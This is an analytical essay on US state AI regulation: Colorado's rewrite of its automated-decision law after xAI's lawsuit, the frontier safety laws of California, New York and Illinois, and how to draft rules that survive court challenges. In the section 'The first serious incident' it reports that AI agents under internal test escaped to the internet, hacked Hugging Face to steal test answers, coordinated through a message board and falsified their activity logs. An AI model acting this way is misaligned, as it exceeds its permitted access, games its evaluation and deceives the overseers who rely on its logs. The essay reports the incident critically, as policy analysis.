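The Colorado order protects firms from enforcement over violations during the pause, even if xAI loses. By contrast, companies covered by the federal ownership rule risked being in default if a higher court revived it. If Colorado adopted final rules on 15 December 2026, xAI filed on 12 January 2027 and the court ruled on 12 April, the attorney general could not pursue any violation that occurred before 27 April, even though the new law would have applied since 1 January.

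In the threshold formula, the order reduces L, the cost of being unprepared, but does not change the law's chance of survival. Suppose an employer's compliance programme costs $400,000 if built now or $480,000 if rushed later, and half of the $400,000 would keep its value if the law did not survive. If being unprepared would cost $100,000 on average, the employer should build now if it thinks the law has at least a 53% chance of surviving. If the order removes that $100,000 cost, the threshold rises to 71%.

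In practice, employers still have some reason to prepare before the ruling. Fourteen days is too short to set up and staff an appeals process, so an employer that waited for the ruling would probably be in violation afterwards. The new law normally gives a firm 60 days to fix a violation after a warning, but the attorney general can skip the warning if the firm broke the law knowingly. An employer that had deliberately postponed the work would find it hard to deny that it knew it was breaking the law.

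### Which duties survived the rewrite

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* repeals the old provisions and replaces them with new ones, but it keeps some of the old duties.

| Duty | 2024 law | 2026 law | Value of work already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers | Dropped | Bias tests may still help in discrimination suits |
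| Risk-management programme | Deployers | Dropped | Some, for the firm's own use |
| Impact assessments | Deployers | Dropped | Little in Colorado, apart from the list of systems and uses |
| Documentation for deployers | Developers | Kept | Most |
| Notice that AI is in use | Deployers | Kept; a prominent public notice is enough | Most |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Deployers | Kept; due within 30 days | Most |
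| Correction of data and human review | Deployers | Kept; review only as far as "commercially reasonable" | Most |
| Records | Mainly of impact assessments | Proof of compliance, kept for three years | Logs and version histories keep theirs |

Colorado kept the correction and review duties, which require systems built for that one state. The power-plant evidence suggests that firms would be most likely to delay this kind of investment. Impact assessments had looked safer to prepare because a firm could reuse them elsewhere, but Colorado dropped them. An employer operating only in Colorado would therefore have done better to build the notice and appeals process first.

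The formula can handle this if a firm estimates each duty's chance of survival instead of the whole statute's. A firm that followed the bills as well as the lawsuit could have guessed which duties were most likely to survive. Businesses had criticised the broad risk-management and impact-assessment duties, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*, and a bill in the August 2025 special session already relied heavily on disclosures by developers to deployers.

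Firms have some new work to do even on the duties that survived. The new law covers a system only if its output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, so firms have to check again which of their tools count. The reviewer of an appeal must be trained, must have the authority to overrule the system, and may not simply accept its output. Some organisations no longer need most of their preparations, including Colorado hospitals covered by federal health-privacy law, which are now largely exempt except when they use AI in employment decisions.

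The rewrite left firms with some legal reasons to test for bias. A person who loses a job or a loan because of a discriminatory system can still bring a claim under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination law, and the new Act requires courts to divide fault between developer and deployer. It also voids contracts that would make one of them pay for the other's discrimination. But complying with the Act is not a defence, so work done only to earn the old presumption of reasonable care no longer serves a purpose.

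Some of the surviving work is also useful in California, whose rules on automated decisions apply from the same day. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) finds that both states cover lending, housing, education, employment and health care, but that California's rules apply only to systems that substantially replace human judgement. If a recruiter carefully reviews an AI ranking of job applicants and makes the final choice, the employer may fall outside California's rules and still be covered in Colorado. The employer could use the same notices and trained reviewers in both states, but only Colorado would require them.

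### Did the lawsuit cause the rewrite?

Colorado officials had doubts about the 2024 law nearly two years before the lawsuit. When Polis signed it, he expressed "reservations" and said he worried about its effect on the industry and about a patchwork of state rules. Weeks later he, Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, announced that they wanted to revise it. Weiser's willingness to suspend enforcement in 2026 therefore does not show that he expected to lose the lawsuit.

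Polis's working group delivered a new policy framework in March 2026, the month before xAI sued. The Colorado Senate Democrats said the eventual bill adopted many of the group's recommendations. The rewrite also appears to have influenced the lawsuit. StateScoop reported that when the parties requested a pause, they cited the possibility that the legislature would replace the law before its session ended in mid-May.

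The timing is the best argument that the lawsuit influenced legislators. Jenner & Block noted that they had previously agreed only to postpone the law. They introduced SB 26-189 on 1 May, four days after Chung's order, and both chambers had passed it by 9 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The bill also removed the duty that xAI and the Justice Department had attacked most directly.

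Even without the lawsuit, the end of the session and the 30 June start date would have pushed legislators to act, if only to postpone the law again. The duty of care had also been central to business criticism before the suit. The lawsuit may well have helped legislators pass a full rewrite instead of another delay, but business pressure and the governor's doubts probably explain much more of the rewrite's content. The effect of federal pressure is harder to separate from that of the lawsuit, because the executive order came four months before the suit and legislators already knew that the administration might sue.

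The rewrite also weakened the lawsuit. SB 26-189 drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the diversity exemption, the two provisions that most of the equal-protection claim challenged. The Justice Department made no other claim. xAI could still argue that the required notices and documentation compel speech, or that terms such as "materially influence" are vague.

xAI might first have to show that the new law affects it. The Act excludes general chatbots if nobody markets or intends them for decisions about jobs, loans and the like, and if their terms of use forbid that use. If Grok meets both conditions, xAI could stay outside the law at almost no cost, and would have difficulty showing that the law harms it. Showing harm would be easier if xAI sold Grok to employers for screening applicants.

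### Rules due by 1 January

The new law requires the attorney general to adopt rules by 1 January 2027 on explanations of adverse decisions, correction of data and human review. Under the order, xAI's deadline also depends on those rules.

Weiser's office took informal comments until 13 July and published a draft on 11 August. The draft extended duties to "midstream" developers and set detailed standards for when AI materially influences a decision, according to Byte Back (2026), a legal blog. The office planned to circulate a revision by 23 September, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, but the revised draft is dated 6 October. At the hearing on 26 October, business groups asked for more time. EPIC and other consumer groups wanted stronger rules.

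Colorado had not adopted final rules by the hearing, and there was no sign by the end of November that it had done so. As of 16 November, the date of the latest available court record, xAI had not filed its motion and Colorado had not filed an answer.

Firms have known the main duties since May, which gives them about seven and a half months to prepare, but they could have only a few days to prepare for the details. An employer could write its public notice in the summer of 2026, but might have to redo its rejection letters in late December, after seeing the final standard for explanations. That would leave little time to retrain the staff who send them.

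The October draft kept the 1 January start date. Its cover letter said the attorney general would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adjusted. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise would not bind future enforcement decisions and did not define "egregious" or "intentional". The objection is good, especially since Weiser's last term ends in January 2027 and a successor will do most of the enforcing.

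The successor Act may have few people to enforce it. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first fiscal year, assuming it would need less than half of one extra full-time employee. The department can also use existing staff, but a small employer could reasonably think it was unlikely to be caught. No one else can enforce the Act, because it gives consumers no new right to sue.

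### What firms did

Firms' behaviour is much harder to establish. The 2024 law never took effect, so no firm had to publish a notice or complete an impact assessment under it, and Colorado has no equivalent of FinCEN's running count of reports. Littler's suggestion to wait and Baker McKenzie's advice to stay prepared do not show what their clients did.

The Chamber's comments are only slightly more informative. Crenshaw questioned whether the timeline was "remotely possible" and asked for at least twelve months after the final rules. A business group would have reason to ask for more time even if most of its members were ready, though many may well have been unprepared in October. A company that had finished preparing would have had little reason to write to the attorney general.

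xAI's choice is on record, since it sued 82 days before the old law was due to start. That does not show whether it had postponed any compliance work in the meantime, or whether it had planned to do any.

The new law requires the attorney general to report each year, starting in January 2028, how many enforcement actions the office has filed, how many firms it gave time to fix a violation, and how many of those firms failed to do so. These figures will cover only the violations the office finds, and will come too late to show how firms prepared.

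The April order could provide better evidence sooner. From 1 January until two weeks after the court's ruling, deployers will have a legal duty to post notices but will face no penalty under the Act if they don't. A researcher could check the job-application pages of employers known to use AI screening during that period and again afterwards. If few had notices during the period and many had them later, that would be good evidence that employers had waited until the duty could be enforced. But a notice costs little to post, so the comparison could not show whether an employer had also trained anyone to review the decisions.

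## Do frontier developers' safety investments depend on contested state laws?

The effect of state law is harder to isolate for frontier developers than for Colorado's employers, because several developers published safety policies years before any state required one. When such a company tests a model and reports the results, it may be obeying the law or doing what it would have done anyway. The record since California's law took effect in January 2026 suggests that core testing depends little on state law, while reporting to governments and letting outsiders inspect company records depend on it much more. No court has suspended any of the frontier laws, so there is no example yet of how a developer responds when one is suspended.

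### What the three laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) follow one template. They cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks. A catastrophe is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or a model escaping its developer's control.

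| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

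McGuireWoods (2025) describes California's terms, the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes New York's, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes those of Illinois. Normally every three months, large developers must also send each state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

New York rewrote its law before it took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version, signed in March 2026, adopted California's thresholds and much of its wording, so a developer that had prepared to comply with California's law had little to redo.

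The audit is the most demanding addition. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor gets access to all materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted ones, and its pay may not depend on its findings. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, including with its own framework. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

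The fines are small for companies of this size. If an audit programme costs $4 million a year, as in the earlier Illinois example, a developer that cared only about fines could save money by skipping it, unless the attorney general counted the missing audit and the missing report as separate violations. Large developers are therefore unlikely to comply because of the fines alone.

### Why nobody has sued over them

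No lawsuit against any of the three laws was publicly known by early December 2026. The closest case challenges AB 2013, another California law, which requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI sued to block it in December 2025. In March 2026 a federal judge denied a preliminary injunction, finding that the company had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* points out that a broad free-speech ruling from that court could also undermine SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law.

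One explanation for the lack of lawsuits is that opponents won much of what they wanted in the legislature. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, limited some reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm, and took assessments of internally used models out of public view. xAI's behaviour supports this explanation. The company has sued over AB 2013 and Colorado's law, but it responded to SB 53 with the cursory framework that Bullock criticised. If a company can comply with so little effort, it has little to gain from suing.

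Developers' public positions probably matter too, though less. Anthropic supported SB 53. OpenAI had opposed it, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. It would be awkward for a company to challenge a law in court just after asking the state to expand it. But its trade association could still sue, as CCIA did in Texas, so this awkwardness doesn't fully explain the lack of a court challenge.

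Timing partly explains the lack of lawsuits against the New York and Illinois laws. Challengers often sue in the last few months before a law takes effect, so someone could still sue over either one. California's law has already been in force for eleven months, so timing does not explain the lack of a suit there.

Opponents may also be waiting to see how judges treat compulsory disclosure about AI in xAI's appeal, which xAI is paying for. Lawfare describes California as an early test case for the free-speech questions such laws raise. A challenge to SB 53 looks more likely to succeed than it did in March, because the Ninth Circuit has since held that California's requirement for climate-risk reports probably violates the First Amendment, and a safety framework is a similar kind of disclosure. A firm that expects Congress to override the state laws also has less reason to pay for its own lawsuit.

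The low cost of complying seems the best explanation so far, but it would not protect the Illinois audits. The audits are the part of the template most likely to provoke a lawsuit, because they are a significant expense and no leading developer had to commission them before.

### New work and relabelled work

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three set out dangerous capabilities to test for and safeguards to apply when a model reached them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) finds the same structure in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so legislators had largely written an existing industry practice into law.

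California did this deliberately. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that SB 53 trusts companies to design their own risk management and gives public bodies some power to check it. Tyler Johnston, founder of a watchdog group called the Midas Project, put it more bluntly, saying, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

OpenAI's record shows how hard it is to separate new safety work from old. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the legal requirement. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model in four categories (cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control) and assign a risk tier in each. The Midas Project then alleged at least three breaches of SB 53. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest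 model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI assigned no tiers when it released GPT-5.6 in preview, the full GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

The company still tested the models under its older Preparedness Framework and gave Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. It told Fortune that this framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and that the newer document explains how its practices fit specific legal requirements. It also said it is "confident" it complies.

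On this evidence, most of OpenAI's testing would have happened without SB 53. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of loss of control. The legal document added that category, but OpenAI published no result for it. The company may have done the assessment without publishing it, and no court has ruled on the allegation. If the Midas Project is right, the law changed OpenAI's written promises more than its practice.

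| Work | Before the laws | What the laws add | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Several large developers had one | A duty to have one and follow it | OpenAI wrote a second document; a watchdog disputes its compliance |
| Report on each new model | Common, as "system cards" | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | OpenAI's cards omit the tiers it had promised |
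| Incident reports to the state | Not required | Fixed deadlines | California has published no count |
| Summaries of internal-use risks | Not required | Usually every three months, in confidence | Nothing public |
| Outside audits | Voluntary, on terms the developer negotiates | Yearly in Illinois from 2028 | No duty yet in force |

The last row is the best evidence that law makes a difference, because rigorous audits did not spread without a law, even though frameworks did. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required yearly outside audits of leading developers. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments still relied on public information. When developers did let assessors see more, they usually did so under one-off contracts whose terms few outsiders could read.

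The new paperwork may have little value by itself. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the quarterly summaries could become a formality because companies must file them even when nothing has changed. That will depend on whether anyone at California's Office of Emergency Services reads them and asks questions.

### The first serious incident

In June and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally exploited a software flaw to reach the internet and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 agents found a message board that some of them had set up, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. Some also falsified parts of their activity logs.

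Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The other states' laws might not have covered it either. Illinois counts a model's deception of its developer as a critical incident if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, but excludes tests "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking skill, so Illinois could argue that the exclusion did not apply, but it would still have to show the increased risk.

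OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway and let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed incidents of their own that SB 53 did not cover. These disclosures are evidence that developers share some bad news voluntarily. But OpenAI limited the investigators to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities in May, and the investigators agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. Reuters also linked OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May, in which agents took over a German website. The companies decided what outsiders learned, and an audit law would restrict their freedom to do so.

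At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

Enforcement has since picked up. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company in mid-November. His office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports claims of deceptive safety statements and public nuisance. A state could bring those claims without SB 53, so a developer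 that cut its safety work because a court had blocked the law could still face them.

New York is also preparing to enforce its RAISE Act. Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, and a separate state office has opened registration, which large developers must complete by 1 January, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

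### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 gives some idea of what a company keeps when its promises are voluntary. The original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to stop training more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place first. Version 3 dropped the commitment to do this unilaterally. It separated the steps Anthropic would take by itself from those it thought the whole industry should take, and committed the company to regular risk reports and a published safety roadmap.

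Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also said that no single company could put some of the strongest safeguards in place alone, and that the federal government had shown little interest in safety rules. In 2023, the company had hoped its policy would encourage other developers, and eventually governments, to adopt similar limits.

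Critics replied that a promise to stop matters only when stopping would hurt the company, and that Anthropic had withdrawn its promise as that point approached. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told Time that he understood the decision but worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually with no single moment that alarmed anyone.

A pause by one company might achieve little, as Anthropic argued, but outsiders can no longer rely on a safeguard they had been told to expect. Anthropic dropped the promise that could have cost it the most and kept the testing and publishing, which are cheaper and which customers and regulators also want.

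SB 53 would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping the pledge. The pledge was in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic kept as a voluntary document separate from the compliance framework it wrote for California. Even if the pledge had been in the compliance framework, the company could have removed it by publishing the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state laws make it harder for a company to break its commitments unnoticed, but they still allow it to weaken them.

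A lawsuit did not prompt the change either, so it is not an example of a firm responding to an injunction. It does support a related worry about preemption, because Anthropic's reasoning implies that a developer will accept a burdensome limit more readily if the same limit binds its rivals. If Congress removed the state laws without replacing them, each company would again decide alone whether to accept such limits. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that companies have begun adopting a self-regulatory safety framework set out by President Trump. Without a legal duty to follow it, they could retreat from it in the same way.

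### Who would be expected to wait

A large developer has little reason to delay its framework or core tests, because it already has both and uses them to comply with laws in three states and the EU. Losing one of those laws would change little. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the state laws' shared template a de facto national standard, and lawmakers quoted by Dougherty (2026) say the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market.

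The audit is different because only Illinois requires it. A large developer could reasonably wait to sign a long contract until it knows whether Congress will act, and in the meantime pay for the less expensive trial audit that Levi and colleagues suggest. If it waited until late 2027, it might have to compete for scarce auditors.

Davis Polk explains that under the RAISE Act all frontier developers must publish reports on their models and report critical incidents, but only large ones need a framework. A start-up below the revenue threshold therefore has good reason to postpone the work required only of large developers, but it risks being unprepared if it grows suddenly. If its revenue first passes $500 million in 2028, it becomes a large developer in Illinois on 1 January 2029 and has 90 days to retain an auditor. A company growing that fast would need to start looking for one well before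 the law required it to, and it is also the least likely to have compliance staff to spare.

Firms that only deploy AI have no obligations under these laws. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* explains that SB 53 applies to the development stage and not to later uses. A bank or hospital that buys a model is instead subject to laws like Colorado's. Deployers are the most likely to wait before investing in compliance, because they are numerous, hard to monitor and often have no testing programme that predates the law. The good record of a few large developers on published frameworks is not evidence of how deployers will behave.

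### What public data cannot show

Nobody outside the companies knows how much any frontier developer spends on complying with SB 53, how many people work on it, or whether either figure changed after the president signed his executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. Published frameworks do not reveal this, because a forty-page document could take two lawyers a month or a hundred engineers a year.

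Official reports will help only a little, because none of them will show whether a particular developer cut back during a legal challenge. California's Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised, combined information on safety incidents every year from 2027. New York's first such report is due in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. The quarterly summaries of internal risks are confidential.

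A few extra figures would make this question much easier to answer. Each large developer could report how many full-time staff work on each of dangerous-capability testing, incident response and legal compliance, and how much it pays outside assessors. It could also list the tests it ran on each model and mark those it was already running before a law required them. An auditor could check the figures without the company publishing trade secrets.

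The figures would need to be quarterly because annual totals could miss a temporary cut. The Texas injunction against the app-store law lasted five months, and a developer could dismiss a team and rehire it within a similar period. If the Ninth Circuit rules broadly for xAI, quarterly figures from before and after the ruling would be the first direct evidence of how frontier developers respond when a court puts their safety duties in doubt.

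## Writing AI rules that courts are likely to uphold

xAI's appeal concerns California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data, covering twelve topics such as where the data came from, how much there is and whether any of it is under copyright. This duty is much smaller than those in the frontier laws, but the appeal could unsettle those laws too. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not ruled ten days later, so the duty remains in force, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

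Legislators can improve a law's chances in court through what they require and how they word it. Free speech challenges matter most for AI safety laws because so many of these laws require companies to publish information.

### What a state can make a company say

The result of a compelled-speech case depends largely on which of three tests the court applies. Under the most lenient, from the Supreme Court's *Zauderer* decision (1985), a state may require a seller to give "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the rule is reasonably related to a substantial public interest and does not unduly burden the seller. Under the intermediate test, from *Central Hudson* (1980), the state must show that the rule directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. If the speech is not commercial, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, under which the state needs a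 compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law, and usually loses.

In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal applied the intermediate test to AB 2013, in a ruling that The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces at length. He thought the summaries were commercial speech because they help people decide which model to use. xAI argued that California was trying to influence Grok's viewpoints through its training data, but Bernal found nothing in the statute to suggest that. California's win was narrow, and more evidence could change the result. Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually prevail on free speech, but he refused the injunction because xAI hadn't shown that it was likely to.

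xAI also claimed that the law took its trade secrets without compensation. To win on that, it had to show that the information it would have to publish really was a trade secret, and PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that the court found the claim too abstract.

On appeal, xAI is asking for strict scrutiny. Harrow and Rashkovich (2026), in *Brief of Amici Curiae Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology*, argue for the *Zauderer* standard and compare training data summaries to food ingredients lists. They point out that xAI's lawyers had compared training data to ingredients when arguing about trade secrets. The Knight Institute, a free speech organization, also filed a brief supporting California, which it describes in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). But Danielle Forrest, one of the appeal judges, asked California's lawyer where the state's power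 to demand information would end.

The Ninth Circuit had set one limit in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). AB 587, another California law, required social media companies to report how they moderated categories of content such as hate speech and disinformation. In the same case, Shubb (2023) had refused to block the law, just as Bernal later refused to block AB 2013, but the appeals court reversed. A platform's existing terms of service might be commercial speech, but AB 587 went further by making companies restate their practices in the state's categories and so reveal their opinions on politically charged subjects. AB 2013 is much safer legally because it requires companies to disclose what went into a product.

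The climate ruling of 9 November 2026 drew a similar line, as Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains. The judges let California require companies to report their own emissions because they saw those reports as commercial speech. They applied strict scrutiny to reports on emissions by suppliers and customers, because those concern other people's conduct. They also applied it to the climate-risk reports under SB 261, which call for predictions about future laws, lawsuits and reputational damage. California probably loses on both. (The opinion estimates that SB 261 covers about 2,675 companies, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026). That is far below OneStop ESG's 10,000, and would mean that nearly 6% of covered companies had filed voluntarily by May.)

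An AI safety framework contains both kinds of statement. The tests a developer ran, their results and who can stop a release are facts about its own product and conduct, much like a factory's emissions. An estimate of how likely a model is to contribute to a catastrophe is a forecast, and a developer could argue that the state is forcing it to take sides in a public debate about AI risk. The judges in the climate case also thought California could have used less restrictive means than SB 261, such as regulating emissions directly. If a court applied that reasoning to AI, a state that chose disclosure as the milder option could lose because it had not regulated the models themselves.

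A legislature can reduce the risk by requiring companies to publish facts and send their forecasts to a regulator in confidence. The Ninth Circuit was more lenient about reports to government in *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025), which upheld an Oregon law on drug prices. According to Part of the Appeal's *What you don't know can hurt you*, the decision reserves strict scrutiny for reports that demand a political or ideological statement. The Oregon law also kept trade secrets off the public website unless publishing them served the public interest. But in June 2026 the Supreme Court asked the federal government whether it should hear the drug makers' appeal. The Court makes such requests in only about a dozen cases a term (Morgan 2026, *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge*), so legislators should not treat *Stolfi* as settled.

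Legislatures should also gather evidence before they vote. In the climate case, California argued that some companies had misled the public about their environmental records, but the court did not think the evidence showed this was routine. The state also offered no relevant evidence that reporting suppliers' emissions would reduce them. A legislature that wants AI test results published should be able to point to cases where publication led a customer or developer to act differently.

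### Permission before publication or release

A law that requires government approval before people can speak is a prior restraint, and courts are much more hostile to prior restraints than to disclosure duties. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines two strict policies of this kind: classifying dangerous AI research as secret, and requiring a licence before a company trains or releases a model.

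Classification is more open to legal challenge. To stop a publication in advance, the government must show that it would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. The government failed this test in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971. In 1979 it persuaded a trial judge to stop a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. No higher court ruled on that order, so it is weak precedent for classifying information whose danger is less certain. A legislature could lower the legal risk by restricting access to a dangerous model but not the publication of research papers.

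Mark and Scher are more optimistic about licences. They think courts will probably protect training algorithms as speech, because engineers read and discuss them, but not a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because these instruct a machine. A critic could reply that function and expression are hard to separate in a language model, since its whole function is expressive. If the First Amendment does apply, a licence needs four safeguards: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a requirement that the government justify any refusal. Prompt decisions may be the hardest to provide, since evaluating a new model properly takes time.

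Some licence conditions may also depend on what a model says. For example, a regulator might refuse to license a model until it stopped giving instructions for making a biological weapon. A court could treat that as a content restriction and apply strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher's best precedent for upholding such a condition is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups. The government did not have to prove that the groups in the case were about to attack the United States. The comparison works fairly well for biological weapons, but Mark and Scher accept that loss of control over an AI system may seem too abstract to some judges. Since they wrote, OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face. That incident would help a state argue that the danger is real, though it caused nothing like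 a catastrophe.

Direct bans on certain outputs raise the same problem. xAI has challenged a Minnesota law that bans AI tools that generate realistic nude images of people and sets penalties of $500,000 per violation. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) argues that the law covers more than the apps it was meant to stop. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge refused an injunction mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law and asked for relief three days before it took effect. xAI has appealed. A law can survive its first hearing because of the challenger's timing, which gives its drafters little assurance that it will survive later ones.

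### The grounds that do not involve speech

**Interstate commerce.** In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in tight confinement, although nearly all the pork sold there comes from other states. A state law is not invalid just because it changes how companies behave elsewhere. Courts mainly ask whether it favours local businesses over those from other states. Challengers can also argue that a law's burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits, but the justices disagreed about how judges should weigh the two, and such claims rarely succeed. An AI duty would be most open to challenge if it applied to a company that trains and uses a model entirely in other states. Drafters can tie duties to models offered or used in the state and apply the same thresholds to local and outside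 firms.

**Equal protection.** Courts uphold most distinctions between businesses if there is any rational reason for them, so a duty that applies only to firms with more than $500 million in revenue should survive a challenge. Courts are much stricter about distinctions by race or sex, which makes anti-discrimination duties the most open to challenge, especially if the law exempts diversity efforts, as Colorado's first AI law did. A legislature can avoid most of the risk by requiring firms to test for discrimination that existing law already forbids and leaving out such exemptions.

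**Vagueness.** A law is too vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it requires, or if it gives officials so little guidance that they can enforce it arbitrarily. Courts tolerate more vagueness in business regulation than in criminal law, and less where speech is involved. xAI objected that AB 2013 does not define "dataset" and that its list of topics is open-ended. Judge Bernal noted that xAI used the word without difficulty in its own complaint, and that the precise list made the phrase "high-level summary" clear enough. The drafter could have avoided the second objection by making the list complete. Duties that depend on words such as "material" or "reasonable" are more open to vagueness challenges. Examples or numerical thresholds help, although a threshold based on computing power may soon be out of date.

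**Conflict with federal law.** Even without an express preemption clause, a court can find a state law preempted if a company cannot obey both it and federal law, if it obstructs Congress's purpose, or if Congress has left states no room to regulate in that field. Jung's article for WLF suggests that a Senate bill on voluntary AI standards could let federal agencies occupy the whole field, but that seems doubtful because voluntary standards leave room for binding state ones. State duties on how developers build frontier models are most at risk because they are the main target of the bills in Congress. A state can remove most practical conflicts by accepting compliance with an equivalent federal duty as compliance with its own. It can also rely where possible on laws that apply to every industry, which the June draft of the federal bill would have left in place. Even then, Congress could override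 a state AI law if it clearly meant to.

Judges no longer defer to a federal agency's reading of its own powers, and under the major questions doctrine they expect Congress to have clearly authorised any rule of great economic and political importance. A federal agency that used an old consumer or export statute to license AI models would probably lose in court, and Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law. That law should itself set out the main duty, the firms covered and the penalties, and specify which technical details the agency may update. State law places similar limits on state agencies, so courts could strike down detailed rules that an Illinois agency wrote for auditors.

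### One duty drafted three ways

Suppose a state wants frontier developers to manage catastrophic risk. It could write the duty as any of the following.

- **A licence.** "No developer may release a covered model until the AI Safety Office certifies that it meets the catastrophic-risk standard."
- **A duty of care.** "A developer shall take reasonable care to prevent a covered model from causing a catastrophe."
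- **A framework.** "A developer shall publish and follow a framework stating which catastrophic risks it tests for and what it will do if a model fails."

None of the three classifies people by race or sex, so equal protection should not be a serious problem. The other legal grounds affect each one differently.

| Ground | Licence | Duty of care | Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free speech | High risk | Low for testing and security; higher if liability depends on what the model says | Moderate; lower for facts than for forecasts |
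| Interstate commerce | Low if limited to release in the state | Low | Low |
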